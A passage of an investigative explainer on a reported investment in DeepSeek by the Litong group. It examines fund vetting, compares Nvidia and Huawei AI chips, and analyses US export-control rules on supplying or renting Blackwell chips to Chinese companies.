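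Reporters can also look up each fund's partners, but a partner may itself be a partnership. In the first round, the chemicals company Zhejiang Longsheng reached Hangzhou Chengli through a chain that included a subsidiary and two Shanghai entities, according to 韦. An investor who wanted privacy could add more entities to such a chain. Hexi had a record of spreading one holding over several funds and accounts, as the previous section described.

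DeepSeek has reportedly hired CITIC Securities to prepare a stock market listing in Shanghai, but that may not reveal every investor either. 钛媒体 explains that when regulators count shareholders, a fund set up specifically to invest in the company must be traced back to its ultimate investors, but a registered fund with a broader purpose can usually count as a single shareholder. Hengdian's fund may be one of these broader funds.

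Jiangsu Litong Electronics is the only fund backer with a documented link to the Litong group. Its investment in Monolith's fund works out to an indirect stake of about 0.015 percent in DeepSeek.

Jiangsu Litong Electronics' board approved the investment on September 24, and the fund had finished raising money by October 21, which fits The Information's "recently". The company wrote in its September filing that it wanted to find new business opportunities in AI computing and prepare for later business and technical cooperation. That is close to the "closer ties" that The Information described.

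But companies often give reasons like these for investing in a fund, and the filing describes the fund's targets only as unlisted AI companies. If the three sources meant this investment, the headline is technically correct but makes the investment sound much more important than it was. If they meant a different one, there is no known public record of it.

### What the stake is worth to a supplier

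The shares themselves could have been the attraction. DeepSeek's valuation rose from about 351 billion yuan after the first round to about 500 billion before the second, a paper gain of more than 40 percent within a few months. Many investors in the round wanted a financial return and had nothing to sell to DeepSeek. However, 钛媒体 assumes that the second round had the same five-year lock-up as the first, which would delay any profit.

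The stake looks like a weak way to win orders. Investors had no votes and received little information about DeepSeek, and when some asked for better terms through their fund managers, they were mostly told there was no room to negotiate, a person familiar with the deal told 杨. A backer with 0.16 percent could not insist on a supply contract, and one with 0.015 percent might not get a meeting.

An investor could hope to gain DeepSeek's goodwill. 杨 reports that most of the industrial investors cared more about possible cooperation with DeepSeek than the purely financial ones did, and that some internet platforms in the round will go on to do business with it. DeepSeek reportedly encouraged this in September by asking prospective backers to explain in writing what data and business cooperation they could offer.

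CATL is a useful comparison because it, too, is both an investor and a possible supplier. It sells battery systems that data centres use for storage and backup power, and DeepSeek is expanding its computing capacity. CATL's investments in the two rounds add up to roughly 2.8 percent of DeepSeek. No published account of the round mentions a supply contract between them, though one would not be surprising. Investors linked to chipmaking, such as GigaDevice and SMIC's affiliate, are in a similar position.

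The comparison with CATL shows that investing in a future customer was normal in this round, so the Litong group's reported motive is believable and, apart from the product, unremarkable. But CATL has competitors, and friendly relations with DeepSeek might help it win an order that could otherwise go to one of them. Blackwell chips are so hard to get in China that a company able to supply them would hardly need to invest in DeepSeek to get its attention.

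So the group may have offered chips to get shares in an oversubscribed round, rather than bought shares to help it sell chips. The second explanation fits The Information's summary better, but the terms of the round make the first at least as plausible. If the group applied through the normal process, its offer may also be in the written statement that DeepSeek asked for.

### Would vetting have kept the group out?

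Fund managers submitted lists of their backers for DeepSeek to vet. According to 钛媒体, the September criteria favoured industrial companies and listed companies, and set a minimum of 100 million yuan for each backer. Some managers failed to get a place in the round and had to return money they had already raised.

DeepSeek does not seem to have applied the minimum strictly. Jiangsu Litong Electronics fell 5 million yuan short. The vitamin company By-Health and the games company Perfect World put only 50 million each into the same fund, according to 东方财富网's *砺思资本旗下75.2亿元基金完成募集 利通电子等多家上市公司参投* (2026), and one backer of Hengdian's fund committed 11 million. Either DeepSeek made exceptions or the reported rule was looser than it sounds.

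The vetting of investors is only weak evidence against the reported investment. Alice Huang was already a risky investor to accept by September, because The New York Times had written about the US investigation of Megaspeed almost a year earlier. A cautious company preparing for a stock market listing would have had reason to turn her down. But the known criteria were about business value, and a computing company offering scarce chips would have done well on them. The reason for the one known rejection is not public.

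The vetting is better evidence of what DeepSeek knew. If a Litong company came in through a fund, its name was probably on a list that DeepSeek approved, and DeepSeek would have had trouble claiming later that it did not know the company was an investor. It may still not have known about Alice Huang. The name Jiangsu Litong Electronics would have identified a publicly traded manufacturer with a server rental business, and Reuters did not publish her family's past link to its subsidiary, Century Litong, until November.

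## Why would DeepSeek want Blackwell chips?

Developers use AI chips for training, which creates a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, and for inference, which runs the finished model for users. DeepSeek has tried to train models on chips from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, but has so far relied on Nvidia's chips for training, according to a September 2026 Bloomberg report relayed in Ukrainian in *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei* (Сизов, 2026). Blackwell chips would therefore be most useful to DeepSeek for training.

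### How the chips compare

A GB300 is a module with two Blackwell Ultra chips and one Grace processor. The table compares a single Blackwell Ultra chip with one H200 and with both versions of Huawei's current chip, the Ascend 950. The Nvidia figures come from Nvidia's *Inside NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra*. Most of the Huawei figures come from *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech by one of Huawei's leaders (Xu, 2025), and the memory figures for the 950PR come from the research group Epoch AI. One petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second.

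| | Blackwell Ultra | H200 | Ascend 950DT | Ascend 950PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed with 8-bit numbers | 5 petaflops | 2 petaflops | 1 petaflop | 1 petaflop |
| Speed with 4-bit numbers | 15 petaflops | No 4-bit mode | 2 petaflops | 2 petaflops |
| Memory | 288 GB | 141 GB | 144 GB | 128 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB per second | 4.8 TB per second | 4 TB per second | 1.6 TB per second |
| Main low-precision formats | FP8, FP6, NVFP4 | FP8 | FP8, MXFP8, HiF8, MXFP4 | FP8, MXFP8, HiF8, MXFP4 |

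Shorter numbers let a chip calculate faster and hold a larger model, but they are less precise. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, limits the loss of precision by giving each block of 16 numbers its own 8-bit scale factor. The scale factors raise the average storage to about 4.5 bits per number, so Nvidia reports that NVFP4 reduces memory use by about 1.8 times compared with 8-bit numbers, rather than 2 times. Nvidia also reports that accuracy often falls by less than about 1 percent.

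With 8-bit numbers, Blackwell Ultra is 2.5 times as fast as the H200 and five times as fast as the Ascend 950. Nvidia advertises it as 7.5 times as fast as the H200, but that figure compares Blackwell Ultra's 4-bit speed with the H200's 8-bit speed. Nvidia recommends its 4-bit format mainly for inference, so the 8-bit figures are a better guide to training.

The Ascend 950DT does better on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its own memory. When a model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's parameters repeatedly, so memory bandwidth often limits it more than calculating speed does. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DT costs about $20,000 and the comparable Nvidia chip $40,000. At those prices, the two offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar, but Nvidia's offers about 3.4 times as much calculating speed per dollar. DeepSeek therefore has a good economic reason to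 use Huawei chips for inference, even if it would still choose Nvidia's for training.

These are all peak figures from specifications. Epoch AI thinks the real gap is wider, because Nvidia's more mature software leaves its chips idle less often. Epoch also assumes that the 950DTs shipping in 2026 have only 96 GB of memory.

### Why link 72 chips in one rack?

Large models do not fit on one chip. DeepSeek has a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, which would need 1.6 TB of memory at 8 bits per parameter. Eight H200s, the usual number in a server, together have only 1.13 TB. A GB300 NVL72 rack has about 20 TB, and Nvidia describes its 72 chips as acting like a single huge chip.

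The chips in a group have to exchange results constantly and sit idle while they wait for data. Inside the Nvidia rack, all 72 chips can each send 900 GB per second to the others at the same time. Outside the rack, the rate drops to about 100 GB per second, according to Epoch AI. A model spread across nine 8-chip servers has to send much more of its data over the slower network than one that fits in a single rack.

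This matters especially for DeepSeek, whose large models are "mixtures of experts". Each model contains many smaller networks and sends each piece of text to only a few of them. When those networks are on different chips, the chips have to exchange data to process every piece of text, during both training and inference.

Huawei responds by connecting far more chips. In July 2026 it showed a machine with 1,024 Ascend chips and a stated speed of 2,000 petaflops with 4-bit numbers, according to 腾讯科技's *华为“韬定律”新进展* (2026). Two Nvidia GB300 racks, with 144 chips in total, would slightly exceed that speed. Huawei's full system has 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets.

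But a network that large cannot let every chip communicate with every other at full speed. Traffic between distant chips passes through shared links that may be congested, so performance depends on how well the software keeps heavy traffic between neighbouring chips. Epoch AI thinks mixture-of-experts models could suit Huawei's design because their messages are very small. It also notes that Huawei has not published the network measurements needed to judge how well the system competes.

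### How short of computing power is DeepSeek?

DeepSeek trained the model behind its early 2025 breakthrough in two months on only 2,048 H800s, a type of Hopper chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*. By December 2025, DeepSeek had written in a paper on its V3.2 model that it planned to use more computing power for pre-training, the first main stage of training, to close a gap in knowledge with the best American models.

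Ten months later, Shan and Patel wrote in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (2026) that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". DeepSeek had just sold 105.5 billion yuan of shares, so money was probably not the main obstacle. Bloomberg's sources said DeepSeek wanted more of Huawei's best chips than Huawei could make.

There is less evidence of pressure from users. On November 27, an update to DeepSeek's Android app added a button that shows what each exchange would cost at the prices DeepSeek charges software developers. 中财网's *付费前夜 DeepSeek大佬圈都有谁？* (2026) suggests that this may be a step towards charging for the app. DeepSeek might charge to limit demand if it is short of chips, but it might also just want the revenue.

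The clearest sign of DeepSeek's needs is its plan for Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia. In July, Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek intended to add 1 gigawatt of data centre capacity there, in both its own and leased buildings. No Chinese company was operating a data centre nearly that large. DeepSeek aimed to have some of the capacity running by the end of 2027 or early 2028, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力* (2026), an account of the Bloomberg report.

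DeepSeek had been recruiting data centre staff for Ulanqab since April. 刘溪禾 (2026) infers in *当乌兰察布遇见DeepSeek* that DeepSeek was probably already using other companies' facilities there.

### What could a gigawatt power?

A rough estimate of how many GB300 racks the site could run takes four steps:

1. Each rack has 72 chips that draw up to 1,400 watts each, or about 101 kilowatts in total.
2. Assume that the rack's other processors, switches and parts add 40 percent. The rack then draws about 141 kilowatts.
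3. Assume that cooling and electrical losses add another 20 percent, for a total of about 169 kilowatts.
4. Dividing 1 gigawatt by 169 kilowatts gives about 5,900 racks, or 425,000 chips.

If the gigawatt covers only the computing equipment and not the cooling, the number of racks rises to about 7,100. At Epoch AI's price of $40,000 per chip, 425,000 chips would cost $17 billion, more than DeepSeek raised in its second round.

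No intermediary could plausibly smuggle enough chips to fill such a site. DeepSeek's known plan for it relies on Huawei chips. Bloomberg reported in September that DeepSeek wants to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs there for inference. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) notes that even these would account for only part of the site's eventual capacity.

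About 32,000 Blackwell Ultra chips, in 444 racks, would match the 8-bit speed of that entire Huawei order. Matching its memory bandwidth would take 80,000 chips.

A much smaller number of Blackwell chips could still make a big difference to training. If the Litong group could provide 5,000, then with the same assumptions those chips would use about 1.2 percent of a gigawatt site's power but have roughly six times the combined 8-bit speed of the 2,048 Hopper chips DeepSeek used for its breakthrough.

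### The December 2025 report

DeepSeek may already have had a cluster of about that size. The Information reported in December 2025 that the company had several thousand Blackwell chips. Six people with knowledge of the matter told the outlet that the chips first went to data centres in countries allowed to buy them, and that smugglers then took the servers apart and brought them into China in pieces.

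In the alleged scheme described by Tom's Hardware, shell companies bought the servers and set up real data centres in Southeast Asia. Contractors for the server makers inspected the sites and confirmed they complied with export rules, and the smugglers then dismantled everything. They reportedly preferred eight-chip servers to 72-chip racks because the smaller machines were easier to move secretly.

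Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of such "phantom datacenters" and received no tips about them. It called that kind of smuggling "far-fetched" but said it pursued every tip.

The reply disputes the smuggling route but does not deny that DeepSeek had Blackwell chips. Nvidia might not have known, since the alleged scheme relied on moving the servers after the inspection. The Information had six sources for this report, twice as many as for its later one about the Litong group's investment, but its opening paragraphs do not indicate how close any of the six were to the chips.

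Later reporting makes the claim more plausible without confirming it. Bloomberg said DeepSeek had relied on Nvidia chips for training, which fits the claim but would also be true if DeepSeek had used only older Hopper chips. The loan filings describe Blackwell hardware in Shanghai, which suggests that such equipment can reach China.

If the December report is right, DeepSeek was willing to use banned chips and already had a supplier. That would make the Litong group's offer believable but not unique.

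The reported preference for small servers also affects what the group could usefully offer. Smuggled 8-chip servers would give DeepSeek fast chips without the advantages of a 72-chip rack. To use full racks, DeepSeek might find it easier to rent them in a data centre abroad. Renting would fit the description of the group's plan as supplying "access" to chips.

### Could Huawei chips replace them?

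DeepSeek's first serious attempt to train on Huawei chips failed. Huawei sent engineers to help train the model, R2, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI.

The position has improved since then. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that a Huawei-led team had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, the generation before the 950 (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training refines an existing model, so this doesn't prove that the chips can handle pre-training. Feng (2026) wrote at the time, in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training.

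On September 30, DeepSeek released versions of several of its software tools for Ascend chips. Shan and Patel, who tested a 950PR and examined the tools, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027.

Liang Wenfeng told investors that training on more Chinese chips was a major priority and that he expected Huawei to begin delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to two people cited in The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.

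Reports conflict on how firm the plan is. In September, one of Bloomberg's sources said DeepSeek had no current plans to use the 950DT for training. Two months later, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) reported that the Ascend 950 would be the main training hardware for DeepSeek's next-generation model. DeepSeek may have changed its plans, or Bloomberg's source may have meant only the first batch of chips. Neither report indicates that DeepSeek will train a major model on the Ascend 950 before 2027.

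Huawei may also struggle to make enough chips. Bloomberg's sources said that shortages of parts such as advanced memory would limit production of the 950DT to hundreds of thousands in 2026, and that DeepSeek's order could take more than a year to fill. Epoch AI's estimates come to about 320,000 for the year, so DeepSeek's order of 160,000 would be half of that. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September that supply could not keep up with demand.

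ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reported that the first computing cluster built with 950DT chips began operating in mid-November and was for foreign customers. There is no known report that deliveries to DeepSeek have started.

Still, Huawei has shown that it can deliver large systems. By September it had deployed more than 1,000 systems built with the older 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). It has also brought forward the Ascend 960DT by nine months, to early 2027, and expects it to be twice as fast as the 950.

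So Blackwell chips would have been most valuable to DeepSeek in late 2026 and 2027, before it could count on Huawei for training. The Litong group reportedly invested at the start of that period. A promise to deliver chips in 2028 would have been much less attractive.

### Did DeepSeek get its H200s?

The H200 was another alternative, and the United States had agreed to let Nvidia sell it to China. In January 2026, two people told Reuters that the Chinese government had approved DeepSeek's purchase of H200s, on conditions that China's state planning agency was still deciding. *AI Innovator DeepSeek Added to China's List for Nvidia H200 Chips* (Potkin, 2026) reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had permission to buy more than 400,000 in total, but gave no number for DeepSeek. Jensen Huang said Nvidia had not been told of the approvals and that he believed China was still finalising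 the licence.

No known public record shows that DeepSeek received any of these chips. The approval shows that DeepSeek was probably trying to buy Nvidia chips openly, but it is not evidence that DeepSeek completed an order.

To match the 8-bit speed of 5,000 Blackwell Ultra chips, DeepSeek would need 12,500 H200s, which would use about 25 percent more electricity. It would also have to split its models across more servers. DeepSeek could afford those costs after its second round, so it would have needed the Litong group much less if it had received a large delivery of H200s.

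## Would it be legal to supply DeepSeek with Blackwell chips?

As of December 2026, almost any substantial supply of Blackwell chips to DeepSeek needs a US licence, whether DeepSeek owns the chips or rents them. When The Information published its story on November 12, renting chips in a third country to DeepSeek was probably still legal, but a new US rule restricted it a week later. It therefore matters legally whether the Litong group offered chips or only access to them.

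| Form of supply | On November 12, 2026 | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping Blackwell chips to DeepSeek in China | Licence needed; officials normally refuse | The same |
| Renting DeepSeek chips that entered China without a licence | Unlawful for anyone who knows how they got there | The same |
| Renting DeepSeek more than about 200 Blackwell Ultra chips in a third country | Probably lawful | Licence needed; officials decide case by case |

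The reported investment is legally separate from any supply of chips, because export controls apply to goods, software and technology. A Chinese or Singaporean company does not need an export licence to buy shares in DeepSeek.

### Which chips need a licence?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces the export controls. They cover Nvidia's advanced chips even when a factory in Taiwan makes them, because the chips depend on US technology. The controls still apply after the first sale, wherever the chips go.

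The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) requires a licence to send China any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, as well as some less powerful chips. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of calculations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it calculates with. If a chip can work with numbers of several lengths, the highest result counts. The licence requirement also covers computers that contain these chips, including a complete GB300 NVL72 rack.

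The H200 and Blackwell Ultra have TPPs far above 4,800, but the chances of getting a licence to export them differ. For China, officials usually apply a "presumption of denial", which means they start from the position that they will refuse. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips below two limits. The TPP figures for the two chips in this table follow from the speeds given in the previous section.

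| | H200 | Blackwell Ultra | Limit for case-by-case review |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | About 16,000 | 60,000 | Below 21,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4,800 GB per second | 8,000 GB per second | Below 6,500 GB per second |

The January rule does not name Blackwell. A much slower Blackwell chip could qualify if it was already on sale in the United States, but the GB200 and GB300 are well over both limits.

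Even H200 exports come with conditions. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders, and its shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely. The easier review applies only to exports from the United States. A Litong company in Singapore that applied to send H200s on to DeepSeek would still face a presumption of denial.

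The government could approve a Blackwell sale, because a presumption of denial is not an absolute ban. No licence to supply DeepSeek with the chips is publicly known.

### Could DeepSeek take delivery abroad?

An exporter would still need a licence to deliver the chips to a DeepSeek subsidiary in another country. Since November 17, 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere.

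In January 2025 the Biden administration moved this requirement into a broader regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration then declined to enforce. Exporters asked whether the older requirement was still in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) answered on May 31 that it was. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), said the guidance resolved an ambiguity. But the bureau holds that the requirement had applied all along, so exporters could be liable for sales they made while they were unsure.

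The test depends on where companies have their headquarters, so an owner's nationality does not settle it. This can matter in cases like Megaspeed, whose shares passed to Swiftdata, a Singapore company with a Singaporean as its recorded owner, around the time the parent-company requirement took effect. The timing does not prove a motive, but a supplier that relied on the ownership records after the transfer would have seen no Chinese parent.

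A Chinese-owned company in the United States can also buy Nvidia chips for use there without an export licence, although it would need one to send them to China. Haslam (2026), in *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned*, reports on two such buyers. One changed its name after the US government blacklisted its Chinese parent, a description that fits Aivres, the former Inspur subsidiary.

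### Renting chips that are already in China

If the Litong group rented Blackwell servers in Shanghai to DeepSeek, no chips would cross a border. The rental could still break US law if the servers had entered China without a licence.

General Prohibition Ten of the US Export Administration Regulations forbids anyone to sell, buy, finance, store, use, lend or service controlled goods while knowing that a violation involving them has occurred or is about to occur. It could apply to the company that runs the servers, a lender that pays for them, and DeepSeek as the user.

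"Knowledge" here includes being aware that something is very likely, and officials can infer it if someone deliberately avoids finding out. Since Blackwell chips have always needed a licence for export to China, a company as sophisticated as DeepSeek would have trouble arguing that it never questioned how the servers got to Shanghai. It might have a defence if it was shown forged licence papers.

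The May guidance allows genuine data centre operators to keep using the chips they already have until further notice. But it covers only operators that otherwise follow the regulations, so it would not protect one that knowingly ran smuggled servers.

### Renting chips in a third country

For most of the past two decades, the US government did not treat remote computing as an export. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in January 2009 that its regulations did not cover providing computing power over a network, and it repeated this in 2014. Customers received the results of calculations but never the chip. On November 10, 2026, China Money Network still described Chinese companies as barred from owning certain advanced chips but able to lease capacity abroad, subject to some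 restrictions.

In May 2025 the bureau warned that suppliers might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer would use the chips to train AI for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial training.

The general exemption was already about to end when the DeepSeek story appeared. Around the same time, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described the coming change, citing two people familiar with the process. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule was meant to treat remote use more like physical shipments.

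The new rule still regulates the movement and use of chips, rather than the rental contract itself:

1. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if it knows the data centre will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China.
2. If the data centre bought its chips for other customers and later starts serving Chinese ones on that scale, the change of use needs a licence too. The owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must apply.
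3. Officials review applications case by case.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Each Blackwell Ultra chip has 60,000 TPP, so 200 of them, or fewer than three GB300 NVL72 racks, reach that limit. Data centres that share work over a network count together. The 5,000-chip cluster considered in the previous section would reach 25 times the limit.

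The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products or posts to show people, but the exemption would not cover training DeepSeek's models. Data centres that served Chinese companies on this scale before the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. If the Litong group had only promised access, it would not get the extra time.

Because of case-by-case review, renting Blackwell chips abroad is the most plausible legal way for DeepSeek to use them in large numbers. But officials seem very unlikely to approve an application from a company linked to Alice Huang, given the spying allegation against her, which Beijing rejects.

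### Were earlier rentals definitely legal?

The November rule also contains what Morrison Foerster call "significant but contestable" assertions about data centres that had already given Chinese companies remote access. So some rentals before November 19 may have been unlawful.

The May guidance requires a licence when chips are "for" a company with a Chinese parent, which could cover chips that the company doesn't own. Alibaba's side reportedly chose Megaspeed's chips and paid in advance, so an official could argue that Megaspeed had bought them for Alibaba. Megaspeed could reply that it owned and ran the servers, and that the bureau had told the industry since 2009 that remote access was not an export.

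No court is known to have ruled on this question. A deal for DeepSeek to rent spare capacity from an existing data centre would have been easier to defend than one for the Litong group to buy servers at DeepSeek's request.

### Singapore and Malaysia

The November rule separately requires a US licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, including the countries where Megaspeed did most of its business. No licence is needed if the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States and the exporter meets reporting requirements. A Litong company in Singapore would need a licence for new Blackwell servers even if it had no Chinese customers.

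Singapore has said it has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, but it does prosecute people who lie to suppliers about where goods are going. That is the basis of the fraud cases involving Aperia and Luxuriate Your Life, described earlier. The Business Times reports that Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong has since said Singapore is reviewing how to strengthen its regulations on illegal trade.

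Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export or transship high-performance American AI chips. The rule affects moving servers out of a Malaysian data centre, but not using them there remotely. In November 2026, Malaysia began advising data centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies that the United States had just blacklisted, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026).

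### What does the blacklist change?

The seven companies, which include Megaspeed, Swiftdata and Alibaba's subsidiary Apex, are now on the Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods. These seven need one for everything subject to the export regulations, and applications face a presumption of denial. The bureau listed them because of a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the bureau's notice does not state that any diversion took place.

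None of the Litong group's companies in China is among the seven. The broader Affiliates Rule would extend blacklisting to companies at least half owned by blacklisted companies, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until January 10, 2027. The rule would probably not affect Century Litong anyway, because its owner on record is Jiangsu Litong Electronics.

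*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. A listing would make little difference to DeepSeek's chances of buying Blackwell chips, because license applications for them already face a presumption of denial. It would mainly restrict DeepSeek's access to less sensitive American products.

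### Who would be liable?

Officials can impose civil penalties on a company that exports without a required licence, even if it made an honest mistake. General Prohibition Ten and the remote access rule, however, apply only if the company had knowledge. To secure a criminal conviction, prosecutors must prove a wilful violation, which generally means that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful.

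The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets a maximum criminal penalty of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation. The maximum civil penalty is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. At $40,000 per chip, an unlicensed sale of 5,000 Blackwell chips would be worth $200 million and could bring a civil penalty of $400 million. The Bureau of Industry and Security can also cut off a company's access to American exports.

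Liability would depend on each company's part in the deal:

- **Nvidia** would be liable for its own unlicensed exports. If a customer secretly moved the chips later, officials would have to show that Nvidia knew or ignored the warning signs. US investigators asked it for records of its Megaspeed sales in May 2025, and it put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list the next month, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Any later sale to Megaspeed would be much harder to defend. Nvidia says it complied with the rules.
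- **A server maker** would be in a similar position, but more exposed if it was the company that shipped the finished machines.
- **A Litong company** would be the most exposed, as the seller, importer or data centre operator. Prosecutors would have to identify which company acted and what its managers knew. Family ties between companies would not be enough.
- **DeepSeek** could be liable for buying or using chips that it knew someone had exported unlawfully, or for helping to arrange the export.

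American prosecutors would find it hard to bring a case against people in China, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, so DeepSeek is more likely to be blacklisted than put on trial.

### Could a promise alone be an offence?

A promise to supply the chips could be illegal even if they never arrive, but The Information's public wording is not enough to show that this one was. US law forbids attempting or conspiring to break the export rules, as well as asking someone else to break them. A conspiracy requires an agreement to do something unlawful, and under the general federal conspiracy law at least one participant must also take a step towards doing it.

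In November 2025 the Justice Department announced charges in Florida against four people over an alleged conspiracy to send Nvidia chips to China. Investigators had stopped two of the four planned exports before they were complete, but prosecutors still included those two in the case.

If the Litong group and DeepSeek agreed that the group would bring Blackwell servers into China without a licence, and someone then began looking for servers, that could be a conspiracy. If the group offered in September 2026 to rent out chips in Malaysia, it was probably promising something lawful at the time. An offer that depended on getting a US licence would be lawful even now.

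The group may also have exaggerated to get into the funding round, with no plan to deliver any chips. That would probably not be an export offence, though DeepSeek might have a complaint under Chinese law. Investigators would need the written offer, or a witness who heard its terms, to tell these cases apart.

### What do China's rules allow?

China does not enforce US export controls and objects to them. When reporters asked about DeepSeek and the Entity List in June 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian accused Washington of overstretching the idea of national security, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026).

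But Beijing has its own reasons to limit purchases of Nvidia chips, since it wants Chinese companies to buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers. DeepSeek reportedly got conditional approval to buy H200s, but no similar approval for Blackwell chips is publicly known.

Data centres with state funding face a stricter policy. Reuters reported in November 2025 that China's government had told new ones to use only domestic AI chips, and those less than 30 percent complete to remove any foreign chips. If officials still apply this guidance, it would be a problem for the Litong group's data centre parks, because local governments paid for much of them.

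Officials may not have applied the policy consistently. The Business Times reports that in late 2025 a finance company wholly owned by a Shanghai government agency lent 90 million yuan to Shanghai Kezhan, whose loan documents described a Blackwell server. The lender may not have known that the server needed a US licence, or may not have considered the licence its concern.

Chinese customs law would still apply to the shipment. An importer could be guilty of smuggling in China if it hid the servers from customs or declared them falsely. If it declared them correctly and paid the tax, it might have broken only American law.

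## Could the Litong group have delivered the chips?

The Litong group could probably have supplied DeepSeek with Hopper chips. Chinese loan records indicate that companies linked to Alice Huang also had some Blackwell hardware, but the most likely total is a few hundred chips, and DeepSeek reportedly had several thousand already. No published investigation has traced any of the group's chips to DeepSeek.

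### How solid is the figure of 240,000 chips?

The Information's November 10 report gives the largest estimate of the group's trade, at least $7.5 billion. Tom's Hardware, relaying that report, puts the number of chips at 240,000, mostly H100s and H200s, and describes a "labyrinth" of companies centred on Century Litong and connected to Megaspeed.

Dividing $7.5 billion by 240,000 gives about $31,000 per chip. That is a realistic price for a Hopper chip without the rest of the server, given that Epoch AI assumes $40,000 for a newer Nvidia chip. The dollar figure and the chip count are consistent, but this only weakly supports either, because someone may have calculated one from the other.

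Earlier totals were lower. In October 2025, The New York Times reported that Megaspeed had bought $2 billion of Nvidia technology in about a year. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, puts Megaspeed's Nvidia imports from 2022 to 2025 at $4.6 billion. The $7.5 billion figure covers a wider network. The total probably grew because reporters counted more companies over a longer period. Adding the three figures would count many of the same chips more than once.

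Later reports have also changed what the figures mean. The New York Times gave $2 billion as the value of Megaspeed's purchases, but Tom's Hardware describes it as the value of the chips Megaspeed was accused of smuggling. Megaspeed served clients from data centres in Southeast Asia, where it could keep chips lawfully, so its purchases don't measure how much reached China. The company denies wrongdoing.

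Public trade data cannot confirm or refute the $7.5 billion. C4ADS searched such data for restricted Nvidia chips sent through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It found 50 shipments by all sellers, worth about $13.4 million in total, less than 0.2 percent of the amount The Information attributes to one network. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the real trade.

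### Servers in the loan records

The other investigations have a firmer basis, though they found far fewer chips. When Chinese companies borrow against equipment, or lease it from a finance company, the equipment can appear in a credit registry at China's central bank. Bloomberg, Reuters and The New York Times used such filings to look for AI servers at companies linked to Alice Huang.

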